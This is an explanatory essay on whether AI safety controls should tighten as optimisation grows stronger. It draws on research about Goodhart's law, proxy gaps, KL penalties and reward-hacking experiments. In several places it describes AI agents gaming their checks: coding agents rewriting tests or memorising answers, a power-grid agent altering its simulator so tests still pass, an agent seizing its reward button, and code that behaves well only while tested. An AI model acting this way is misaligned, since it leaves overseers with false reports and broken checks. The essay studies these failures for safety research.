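# Whether stronger AI optimisation calls for stricter safety controls

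## The argument that stronger optimisation needs stricter controls

Developers train an artificial intelligence (AI) system by giving it a score to raise. What people want from the system, such as sound advice or working software, is hard to measure, so the score nearly always measures something else that usually goes along with it. One argument in AI governance, the study of rules and institutions for AI, is that safety controls should tighten as systems grow stronger, because the harder a system drives up its score, the further its behaviour can drift from what people wanted. A control here is anything that restricts, delays or checks a system, such as a limit on the files it can open or an evaluation before release. A control's stringency is how much it restricts, delays or checks the system, together with how much evidence of safety it requires first.

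### A coding agent and its tests

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software on its own, for a function that calculates delivery dates. The developer supplies unit tests, which are short programs that run the function on sample orders and compare the results with known answers. During training, the agent earns a reward whenever the tests pass, and reinforcement learning makes whatever earned the reward more likely next time. The developer's true objective is a function that gives the right date for every order a customer might place. The proxy, or measurable stand-in, is the share of tests that pass. If the finished function passes all the tests but gets only 70% of real orders right, the difference between the two scores, called the proxy gap, is 30 percentage points.

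An ordinary mistake can open such a gap if the tests happen to miss it. But the agent might also store the sample answers and return them when tested, or edit the test file so that every check passes. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy by means that fail the true objective. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists test rewriting as a typical pattern among coding agents. The survey describes unit tests as narrow because they reward a correct final output and ignore how the system reached it. This leaves them open to reward hacking, although many people assume that automated marking resists it.

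*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a proxy as hackable if there are two policies, or ways of behaving, that it ranks in the opposite order to the true objective. The paper gives the example of a robot that should clean three equally important rooms: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom only, no such reversal can occur. If the owner rewards it for the attic alone, the proxy ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. The central theorem is that, once policies can include any mixture of random choices, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the true objective does, or one of the two gives every policy the same value. But the theorem only shows that reversals exist somewhere among all possible policies,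 so the risk depends a good deal on how hard the system searches. Skalse and colleagues leave open whether a hackable proxy might be safe under limited optimisation.

Optimisation pressure is how hard a process selects for a high proxy score. A common measure of its effect is the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence, which shows how far the optimised system's behaviour has moved from its starting point. For each output, the probability under the trained system is divided by the probability under the starting model. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this ratio over the trained system's outputs, in units called nats. If the starting model edited the tests in one run out of 100, and the trained agent does so in every run but is otherwise unchanged, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. The divergence is also 4.6 nats for an agent that now always writes a careful solution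 which the starting model wrote once in 100 runs, so the measure doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Developers still use it to limit how far a system moves from its starting point. In the standard method of training on human preferences, as Wang and colleagues describe it, the system maximises its reward minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from a reference model.

### What "strength" can mean

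When people call an AI system strong, they may mean that it is under heavy pressure to score well on one proxy, that it is very capable, or that it has wide reach. A team can raise the pressure without changing anything else by training the agent longer against the same tests, or by having it write a thousand candidate functions and keeping whichever scores best. Capability is how well the system performs difficult tasks in general, and a newer model may have far more of it before anyone has trained it against these particular tests. Reach is how much the system can affect. The same model, with the same training, can sit in a sealed test environment or hold the passwords to a shop's payment system.

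Capability, optimisation pressure and reach can easily vary independently. A weak model that produces a million attempts is under heavy selection for test scores, while a highly capable one that answers a single request is under very little at that moment. The literature tends to treat them as one thing. Wang and colleagues introduce their theory as an explanation of why hacking gets worse "as models get smarter", but the mechanism in the theory is search pressure, and they cite growing capability and wider deployment together when they discuss large-scale failure. The difference matters when designing controls, because taking away the passwords reduces reach but doesn't change the proxy gap. Stopping training early reduces the pressure, but the model still has the passwords.

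### From Wiener to Goodhart's law

The worry predates the AI systems it now concerns. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, checkers programs could already beat the people who had programmed them. He then imagined a learning machine in charge of a war. Nobody could train it on real wars, so it would have to learn from war games, and if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. People had better be sure, he wrote, that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". He was speaking of machines whose actions are too fast and irrevocable for anyone to step in, a condition that concerns a machine's reach more than its optimisation pressure. Wiener also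 held that human understanding of machines should develop in step with their performance, which is close to the modern conclusion that stronger optimisation needs stricter controls.

Most writers on the subject cite Goodhart's law, which came from monetary policy. The Reserve Bank of Australia identifies the first paper to refer to it as one that Charles Goodhart, an economist advising the Bank of England, gave at a Sydney conference in July 1975. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned first-person account, explains that central banks in the early 1970s wanted to control inflation and chose as an intermediate target whichever measure of the money supply had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. This led to the law that a statistical pattern that has held so far is liable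 to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The account calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

Strathern (1997), an anthropologist, took the idea beyond economics in *‘Improving ratings’*, a comment on the audit of British universities. Her version is the best known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre (2000) notes that she was following a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin.

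Goodhart and Strathern described what happens once a measure becomes a target, but neither wrote that more optimisation pressure does more damage, which is the claim AI governance needs. Campbell's law, a related principle from social science, is a better precedent. It states that the more a quantitative indicator is used in social decisions, the more it invites corruption. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote Campbell's law in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* and acknowledge that it arguably came before Goodhart's. They then state explicitly that the importance of these effects depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy, so AI makes them especially pressing.

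Manheim and Garrabrant sort the effects into four kinds, which apply readily to the coding agent. In the *regressional* kind, selecting for a high score also selects for luck, so the best of a thousand candidate functions owes part of its score to tests that happened to suit it. In the *extremal* kind, optimisation reaches unusual cases where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Passing tests is a fair sign of quality in the programs people ordinarily write, but a poor one in the strange programs that an intensive search turns up. In the *causal* kind, someone changes the proxy and the goal does not follow. For example, a manager who sees that careful teams write many tests might order a careless team to write more, without making that team any more careful. In the *adversarial* kind, another agent with its own aims exploits the measure, for instance by writing code that behaves well only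 while it is being tested.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, add that the four kinds of Goodhart failure appear at successively higher levels of optimisation power, roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. If they are right, a developer who has corrected for luck may see no sign of the other three until optimisation is already strong, which is a reason to tighten controls before they appear. The ordering is a rule of thumb and has not been proved. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left adversarial effects out of its experiments because the models were not powerful enough for such strategies, and it warned against extrapolating to models that were. That reason for leaving them out probably no longer holds, since surveys now describe test rewriting as a typical pattern.

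### Four premises

Spelled out, the case for stricter controls goes like this.

1. Stronger optimisation widens the proxy gap.
2. A wider gap does more harm when the system can do more.
3. Stricter controls reduce that harm.
4. The reduction is worth what the controls cost.

Therefore the stringency of controls should rise with the strength of the system.

Each premise is plausible but needs more care than it usually gets. The gap between the measure and the goal can widen while results improve. Suppose further training takes the delivery-date function from 60% to 100% on the tests and from 50% to 70% on real orders. The gap grows from 10 points to 30, but customers are better off. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong one,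 under which it is harmful. They prove that which law holds depends on how common very large errors in the measure are. Only the strong law supports premise 2, which requires over-optimisation to cause harm. Skalse and colleagues point to published training runs in which the true reward rose with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. In such cases, early optimisation is no reason for controls, and deciding when to apply them depends on knowing where the drop comes.

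Premise 2 is mostly about how much a system can do before anyone intervenes. Wiener's example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A workshop that made ten bottles a day could have the same error in its goal, but the factory owner is ruined because production is so large and continues for so long before anyone intervenes.

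The weakest link, to my eye an underrated one, would be premise 3 if controls lost their grip just as systems grew strong.

Human review shows how that could happen. A programmer can check a weak agent's ten-line change in a minute, but a strong agent's rewrite of an entire system may be beyond anyone's ability to check before it goes live. Wiener likewise saw that criticism of a fast machine may be ineffective until long after it is relevant. Controls that limit an agent's reach in advance, or that limit the optimisation pressure itself, as the KL penalty does, do not depend on a reviewer keeping up. Another difficulty is that a safety test becomes a target when it decides whether a company can release its product. In its account of the monetary episode, *Goodhart's law* remarks that authorities who have set a target often have an incentive to show success, and may overlook manipulation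 by those they regulate.

Premise 4 has to hold at the margin. As systems get stronger, the harm that a further increase in strictness prevents must grow faster than the drawbacks of that increase. Showing that every system warrants some control does not show that stronger systems warrant more. The drawbacks can grow too, because a stronger coding agent is also more useful, so delaying its release by a month forgoes more benefit.

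The argument also changes terms partway through. Premise 1 concerns pressure, premise 2 concerns reach, and the conclusion concerns "strength", which in policy discussion often means capability. The argument is valid if the three rise together, or if each control is tied to the quantity that creates the risk. Otherwise a rule could restrict a capable model that has not been optimised hard and has no access to anything of value, while missing a mediocre model that has been heavily trained on a bad proxy and has access to the payment system.

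### The rival view

The opposing view starts from the same coding agent but holds that the problem may shrink as systems become more capable, because they better understand what people mean. Many failures of weak systems look like misunderstandings. An agent that doesn't understand what a delivery date is for will fit its function to the samples, because it has nothing else to go on. A more capable agent reads the request, notices that the tests never cover public holidays, and handles the holidays anyway.

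Differences in effort may also support the rival view. Wang and colleagues attribute hacking partly to the fact that exploiting an evaluator's blind spots takes less effort than earning a high score through the real task. They take this to support the claim that hacking worsens with capability, but a model that finds the real task easy has less to gain from a shortcut. If the rival view is right, the weakest systems need the closest supervision, and a rule that tightens with capability puts the strictest controls on the wrong systems.

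Demski and Garrabrant do not advocate this view, but they take its central idea seriously. They ask whether a more intelligent successor could use its intelligence to work out its builder's goals. They also mention a design that might be safe if it could learn human values very precisely, but that becomes more misaligned the more roughly it approximates them. Such a design would get safer as it got stronger.

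Demski and Garrabrant's main reservation is that an agent can know what people want without pursuing it. They consider AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximising agent, whose programmers reward it by pressing a button whenever it does something they like. AIXI could work out what the programmers like, but it would get more reward by taking control of the button. A coding agent good enough to understand a request is probably also good enough to understand the test file, and whether it tries to fulfil the request or just pass the tests depends on what training has made it pursue. Demski and Garrabrant describe an alternative in which the agent uses its existing evaluator to score the expected outcome of each plan, so tampering with the evaluator would not improve a plan's score. If the coding agent judged every plan by the original tests, it would gain nothing by deleting them,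 but it could still pass by storing the sample answers, because the tests would be as narrow as before.

The argument from effort also has a weakness. People give stronger models harder tasks, so the real work may still take more effort than the shortcut, however capable the model becomes.

Both views could be true, since one is mainly about optimisation pressure and the other about capability. A company that trains a more capable model harder against the same tests increases both, and only experiments can show which effect is larger. The damage an agent can do also depends on what it can access. An agent that understands its users very well but still gets one order in a thousand wrong can do more damage if it has the payment system's passwords.

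## How harder optimisation separates a proxy from its goal

The argument's first premise, that stronger optimisation widens the proxy gap, is a statistical claim that one can prove in simple models. It is harder to say whether the true value keeps rising, levels off or falls as the gap widens. That depends on how common very large proxy errors are and whether they tend to come with bad outcomes.

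### Selecting on a noisy score

Suppose the coding agent writes many versions of the delivery-date function, and each version's test score is its true quality plus some luck. Call the true quality G, the luck Z and the score M, so that M = G + Z. Let G and Z be independent, and let each follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with an average of zero. For normal variables, the best estimate of G from a score of m is proportional to m, and the constant is the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M. Luck is unrelated to quality, so the covariance is just Var(G), while the variance of the score is the sum of the two variances. The expected true quality of a version that scores m is therefore

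m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(Z)).

If both variances equal 1, the developer should expect true quality to be half of any score. The best of 10 draws from a standard bell curve averages about 1.54, and the best of 1,000 about 3.24. Scores here have a variance of 2, so the winning scores are √2 times larger, averaging about 2.2 and 4.6, and the winners' true quality averages about 1.1 and 2.3. Keeping the best of n draws gives a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n nats from the starting system, so going from 10 draws to 1,000 raises the divergence from 1.4 to 5.9 nats. The extra selection roughly doubles the gap between score and true quality, but it also roughly doubles the quality of the function that customers receive.

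A developer in this position has no reason to stop selecting by score, but should expect the winner's true quality to be lower than its score. If release requires a true quality of 3, the best of 1,000 scores well above that at 4.6 but will probably fall short.

### When very large errors are common

El-Mhamdi and Hoang keep this additive model but change the shape of the error distribution. They calculate the correlation between the proxy score and the goal among the top fraction of candidates by proxy score. This correlation is close to zero under their weak Goodhart's law and negative under their strong version.

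With normally distributed errors, the correlation between proxy and goal falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the error's standard deviation is a tenth of the goal's, the developer could keep only one in every billion billion candidates and still find a useful correlation among those kept.

An exponentially distributed error illustrates the weak law. Suppose the goal is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the score is the goal plus the error. Once a score exceeds 1, a still higher score gives no more information about the goal. This is because the exponential tail shrinks by the same proportion with every further step, which makes the extra error equally improbable for every candidate. If the error averages 0.1, selection raises the expected goal from 0.5 to about 0.9, and further optimisation neither raises nor lowers it.

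The problem is worse when the proxy's errors have heavy tails. Suppose that the chance of an error larger than x falls only as x to the power −2.5, and compare a perfect candidate, with a goal value of 1, with a worthless one at 0. To score at least 2, the perfect candidate needs an error of at least 1 and the worthless one an error of at least 2, so the perfect candidate is 5.7 times as likely to reach that score. For a score of 10, they need errors of 9 and 10, and the perfect candidate is only 1.3 times as likely to succeed. For a score of 100, the ratio is 1.03, so selecting by score gives the perfect candidate almost no advantage. As the required score increases, the expected goal value therefore rises at first and then falls back towards the average for unselected candidates.

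Among candidates that clear a bar of 10, the worthless ones even score higher on average, at 16.7 against 16.0. They needed larger errors to clear the bar, and a power-law error that must exceed a threshold tends to overshoot it by an amount proportional to the threshold. This is the strong law, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation between proxy and goal can fall to about −0.5.

Extra optimisation pressure is harmful here only in the sense that it loses earlier gains. As long as the error is independent of the goal, the selected candidates can't be worse on average than candidates picked at random, because a higher true value can only help a candidate meet the selection threshold.

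Harder optimisation can push the goal below its starting point only if the proxy's errors depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which outcomes can be arbitrarily bad, though very bad ones are rare. At every level of the goal, the error averages zero and has the same variance, so checking its mean and variance would reveal nothing unusual, but its tail is slightly thicker for worse outcomes. Selecting for ever higher scores then drives the expected value of the goal towards minus infinity. The coding agent resembles this case more than one with independent noise, because editing the test file adds most to the scores of the functions that work worst.

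A proxy that correlates well with its goal in ordinary cases can still fail under strict selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that when the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law, a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 can safely select roughly the top half of candidates, but no smaller share. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. When the goal also has a heavy tail, problems may not start until selection is much stricter, at about one candidate in four million in one of their examples. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, the proxy becomes almost perfect at the top.

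El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender system whose measure underestimates how much past recommendations change what a user asks for. The measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 randomly drawn algorithms, but the algorithm that did best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, when another would have scored 56,539. They do not regard so simple a simulation as compelling evidence about practice, but it shows that even with a correlation of 0.8, the algorithm that does best on the measure can do far worse than another on the goal.

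### Why a KL penalty need not help

The usual safeguard is a penalty on KL divergence, used in the hope that a system that stays close to its starting point can't go far wrong. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this penalty can fail when the proxy's error has a heavy tail, which they define as one that shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

For example, suppose the starting model has a chance of one in 10¹⁵ of producing an output that the proxy overrates by a million points. Training raises that chance to one in 100,000, which raises the average proxy score by 10 points. The KL divergence is roughly the new probability times the logarithm of the increase, or 0.00001 × ln(10¹⁰), which is about 0.0002 nats. Keeping the best of 10 outputs, by comparison, produces a divergence of 1.4 nats. The change therefore barely affects the KL penalty, and the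 true value hardly changes because 99,999 outputs in 100,000 are the same as before.

Kwa and colleagues show that when the error is heavy-tailed, there are always policies with an arbitrarily high proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence whose true value is no better than the starting model's. They find much the same when they drop the KL penalty and keep only outputs above a threshold score, so the problem is not limited to KL divergence. When the error is light-tailed, a small KL divergence allows only a small rise in the proxy. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, loosening the penalty lets the true value grow without limit, as in the noisy-score example, where more pressure always helped.

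Which case applies is partly an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models, which are trained to score answers as people would. They scored 30,000 random sequences of tokens (the word fragments that language models work with) and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model, and they also searched for inputs with extreme scores. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one plot was ambiguous. If a policy used their highest-scoring input 1% of the time, it would move 13 nats from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 points of reward.

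The result also shows only that a bad policy exists, not that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a penalty is more likely to let both reward and divergence grow. The problem also can't arise when the reward has a ceiling. The share of tests passed can't exceed 100%, so the coding agent's proxy has no heavy tail, and its weakness is that the worst functions stand to gain most from cheating. Watch time on a video platform has no such ceiling. Kwa and colleagues also expect that errors in practice are not independent of true value. If they are right, the light-tailed case is no longer reassuring, but this doesn't show that harder optimisation fails there.

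### How rarely a proxy is unhackable

Skalse and colleagues proved that practically every proxy is hackable once policies can include random choices. Unlike all the results above, their theorem assumes nothing about the size of errors.

When the cleaning robot either cleaned a room or didn't, rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen never reversed the owner's ranking of two policies. Reversals become possible once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic six times in ten and does nothing else, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic five times in ten. The first scores higher on the proxy, by 0.6 to 0.5, but the second is better for the owner, who values all the rooms equally, by 1.5 to 0.6. This happens because a policy's expected score changes linearly with its probabilities. Unless the proxy score and the owner's score rise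 in exactly the same direction, some small change in those probabilities raises one and lowers the other.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) treats a proxy condition as a filter on the value functions an AI system might end up with, and proves that any nontrivial misspecification lets some catastrophic ones through. It also proves a milder result, that the tolerable amount of misspecification grows with the number of states that people regard as perfect.

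These results show that a proxy alone can't guarantee that optimising it won't make things worse by the true goal. They are nearly useless for deciding how strict a control should be, because a proxy counts as hackable whether a higher proxy score comes with a loss of a fraction of a point on the goal or a city-wide blackout.

### The curve measured in 2022

Only measurement can settle how these effects combine in an actual language model. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI made the best-known measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers often train chat models against a reward model that has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. Tracking people's actual preferences throughout such training would take an enormous number of human judgements, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable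 numbers inside a model) in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the model itself changes. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold score, they found that these formulas fitted well:

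- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how steeply the gold score rises at first, β describes how strongly over-optimisation lowers it, and both depend on the proxy.

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the score falls back to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at 6.25 nats, or about the best of 1,400 answers, and the gain is gone by 25 nats. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). This peak is hard to locate because the exponential magnifies errors in α/β. A developer who estimates the ratio as 3 when it is 3.5 will place the peak at 55 nats instead of 148.

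The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment with up to 60,000. They note that independent normal noise can't explain a curve that turns down, because the gold score would then always rise with the proxy. Either the noise had a different distribution or another kind of Goodhart effect caused the downturn.

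In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score available at a given KL divergence. Its effect was like that of stopping training early, although they warn that this may depend on training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect. Capping KL divergence at the same figure for every method would therefore restrict reinforcement learning more than best-of-n.

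The finding about model size is harder to reconcile with the simple version of the argument. Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, optimised against the same proxy. The larger model performed better at the start and gained less from optimisation, but it did not over-optimise more. Both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. In this experiment, over-optimisation depended on the optimisation pressure and the quality of the proxy, and the model's capability made little difference.

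The experiment used only two sizes of a GPT-3 model, which is weak evidence for a general rule, and later tests on trained agents address the question more directly. The gold model also stood in for people, and its blind spots may differ from theirs. The experiment is best read as showing that a peak exists and that one can predict where it occurs for a given method and proxy.

### How much pressure the feedback can support

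Gao and colleagues saw that more preference data helped, but they found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, take up that question. In their model there is a large stock of possible answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of them suitable. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers and allows the system to move at most K nats from a base policy that knows nothing about rewards. Whatever method the developer uses, the average gain in true reward can't exceed

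σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The proof derives two upper bounds on the gain and takes the lower. First, a policy that moves only K nats from an uninformed one can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its data. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The developer has no information about any other answer, so even perfect use of the data could only pick the best of those 2pM. The best of N normal draws grows only as the square root of ln N, consistent with the earlier example, where going from 10 draws to 1,000 only doubled the result.

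Suppose σ = 1, one answer in 100 suits a given prompt, and the developer has 100,000 comparisons. Then 2pM is 2,000 and its logarithm is about 7.6, so a budget beyond 7.6 nats can't raise the ceiling on the gain, which is 3.9 standard deviations. With ten times as many comparisons, the useful budget grows by 2.3 nats to 9.9, and the ceiling rises to 4.5. To double the original useful budget to 15.2 nats, the developer would need about 200 million comparisons, 2,000 times the original number.

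Aouad and colleagues conclude that the budget should grow in line with the logarithm of pM, because a developer who raises it faster risks over-optimising the proxy. The 2022 curve shows that this risk is real, but the bound does not imply it, because the bound flattens out and never falls. In their construction, where the proxy makes ideal use of the comparisons, any excess budget is wasted but does no harm. The bound is better read as the point past which extra optimisation pressure brings no gain, so even a small chance of harm is a reason to stop.

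Their experiments repeat the gold-model design on a larger scale. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the preferences, and they trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in the square root of ln M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in ln M accounted for 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better than the square-root form when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies with clean labels, the square-root form was significantly better. The evidence for very slow growth is therefore strong, but the exact formula is less certain. The fits concern the height of the peak, so the advice about where to set the budget relies more on the theory. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human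 judges or with full training of the language model.

This is one of the more useful results for the case for stricter controls. It ties the permissible optimisation pressure to something a developer can count, and it implies that a company can't justify ten times the training effort by collecting ten times the human feedback.

### A fixed goal and a very capable agent

Nothing described so far is a catastrophe in the ordinary sense. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to prove that a capable enough agent will cause one if it is given a consequentialist objective, meaning an objective that rewards outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them. In their example, a coding agent runs the software for a power grid and earns reward for reducing outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the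 agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent couldn't do this because it would struggle to get any change accepted.

In the model, the designer fixes a proxy beforehand, and an agent that knows its environment perfectly chooses whichever policy maximises it. Marklund and colleagues place the threshold for catastrophe between two reference values. The upper value is the best a policy can achieve without knowing the environment or the designer's wishes. An untrained robot that falls over and lies on the floor, for example, is useless but leaves the world as it was. The lower value is what a fully competent agent achieves when it maximises an objective unrelated to what the designer wants. They assume the lower value is close to zero, on a scale from −1 to 1, and far below the upper one.

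Their main theorem gives the minimum information the proxy must contain about the true objective to keep the agent above the threshold. This minimum is D/a, and a proxy with less information leads to catastrophe. Here a is the probability, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the threshold and one whose probability of heads is the lower reference value plus half its standard deviation. Roughly, D reflects the information needed to pick out one acceptable outcome. Any single outcome will probably be unattainable, so the proxy needs a contingency plan that covers about 1/a outcomes.

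How alarming this is depends on the numbers. If the threshold is 0.5, the second coin's probability is 0.001 and a is one in a million, then D is about 4 bits and the requirement is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. A comparison between two answers yields at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 million comparisons, which is a lot but feasible. Marklund and colleagues use far larger numbers for the coding agent, supposing that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. The conclusion that a safe proxy needs a prohibitive amount of information depends on these guesses about the world as much as on the theorem.

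The theorem also needs strong assumptions, most importantly that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed, so we learn nothing about the others from finding that one is bad. But a useful reward model that has learned that people dislike blackouts should also give low scores to blackouts it has never seen. Marklund and colleagues recognise this problem and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups, with perfect generalisation within each group and none between groups. They argue that the requirement stays huge if similar outcomes are about equally attainable, because access to a whole group is then no easier than access to one member. Neither version would apply, however, if a moderate number of features explained most of what people care about across all groups.

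The proof also assumes that the range of results an agent could bring about is statistically independent of what the designer wants. This is doubtful, because people have spent centuries arranging the world to suit themselves. The proof further assumes that the agent perfectly maximises an objective that never changes. Marklund and colleagues point out that current systems usually stop learning before release and may not explicitly maximise anything when in use. They suggest continually updating the objective from human feedback as a possible solution, but leave open whether it would work.

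The remaining theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, supports the more hopeful claim that limiting an agent by the right amount averts catastrophe and still produces value. A KL penalty keeps the agent near the best uninformed policies, and a parameter λ sets how hard it may pursue the proxy. However little information the designer can convey, some proxy and some positive λ beat the uninformed baseline, provided that the baseline policies sometimes differ in true value. The proof constructs such a proxy by shrinking the true reward and adding independent normal noise, then shows that the first small step of optimisation must help on average.

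This result is weaker than the slogan suggests. It doesn't establish how large the improvement is or how to find the right λ, and nobody could build the proxy used in the proof without already knowing the true reward. The result also doesn't cover a proxy whose errors favour bad outcomes from the start.

The theorem, too, is about limiting optimisation pressure, although Marklund and colleagues speak of limiting capability. The penalty in their formula is the kind developers apply in ordinary training, and it would leave a very capable model very capable. The theorem therefore lends some support to controls on how hard a developer trains against a fixed proxy, but no direct support to a rule that restricts every model above some level of general ability.

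*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), by the same authors, drops the comparison with an agent that pursues an unrelated goal. An early version of the previous paper used a definition of that kind, which the new paper calls problematic because it relies on facts about what such an agent would achieve. The upper reference is now the value of the world if nobody deploys the agent. The lower one is the value of a course of events that is unrelated to human preferences and as simple as possible to describe, such as a world whose contents are shuffled at random. Performance is more catastrophic the further it falls from the upper value towards the lower.

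In the paper's small grid world, the value without the agent is about 7.8 and the lower reference is 0, so an agent that brought the expected value down to 3.9 would have undone half of what people had built up. A robot that knocks over a vase also does worse than no robot, but by a trivial fraction of that distance. The change removes an assumption from the definition, which leaves more to prove. Whether a capable agent with a flawed objective would reduce the value that much is now a separate question, which the new paper does not answer.

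## Whether more capable AI systems exploit proxies more

Proofs about selection don't establish whether a more capable system will exploit the same proxy more. Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that a larger language model over-optimised no more than a smaller one, but neither model could plan a way round its evaluator. Later experiments have used agents that can. Their results look contradictory because the experiments changed different things, such as the size of the model, its training, the difficulty of its task or the length of its search.

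### Small agents in simulated worlds

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) is an early systematic study from before language-model agents were common. The researchers trained reinforcement learning agents in four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They also wrote nine deliberately flawed proxies. Four gave part of the goal the wrong weight, four replaced or left out part of it, and one measured the right thing on only part of the road. They trained each agent on a proxy, then scored it on the true reward.

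They mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, increasing it by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. As the network grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it fell abruptly at a particular size, where the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

In one of the abrupt cases, a highway merge, the goal was to keep commutes short, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks controlling a car on the slip road learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger networks learned to stop the car before it merged. The many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, so the average speed rose, but the average commute became much longer because the people in the stopped car were stuck. A designer who tested several of the smaller sizes could have concluded that the proxy was fine.

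In Riverraid, greater capability helped agents earn the true reward, which was the ordinary game score. Players normally score by destroying enemies, but one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks shot less but flew better, and they survived long enough to collect points by passing checkpoints. The proxy therefore worked quite well despite looking perverse, though some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation kept running.

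Whether the larger networks failed in the COVID-19 simulation depends on what counts as the true objective. They imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues score this as a failure because their true reward includes the political damage from restricting people before an outbreak is visible, and the proxy omits it. A public health official might well prefer the larger networks' policy.

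The researchers also varied other kinds of strength one at a time. Finer control over a car's acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy score stayed about the same. More accurate information about infections lowered the true reward slightly. In Riverraid, with a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth flying, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Larger networks did not cause a similar drop on what seems to be the same proxy, so the drop probably came from optimisation pressure, not network size.

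But these networks could do nothing beyond their one simulated task. Making such a network larger mainly makes it better at maximising its proxy, so the experiments can hardly separate the effect of capability from that of optimisation pressure. The two are easier to separate in a language model, which has broad abilities before anyone trains it against a particular proxy.

### The same training at three model sizes

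*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) comes closer to a controlled test of capability in language models. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train coding models on programming contest problems. The proxy was the share of tests passed in an incomplete set, which had three known loopholes that let a program pass without solving the problem. The researchers measured the true objective with a complete set of tests that was not used in training. They counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the proxy and less than 10% on the complete tests.

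With the same proxy and the same amount of training, hacks made up 8% of the final solutions from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% from one with 7 billion and 65% from one with 14 billion. Model size made a large difference even though optimisation pressure was roughly constant.

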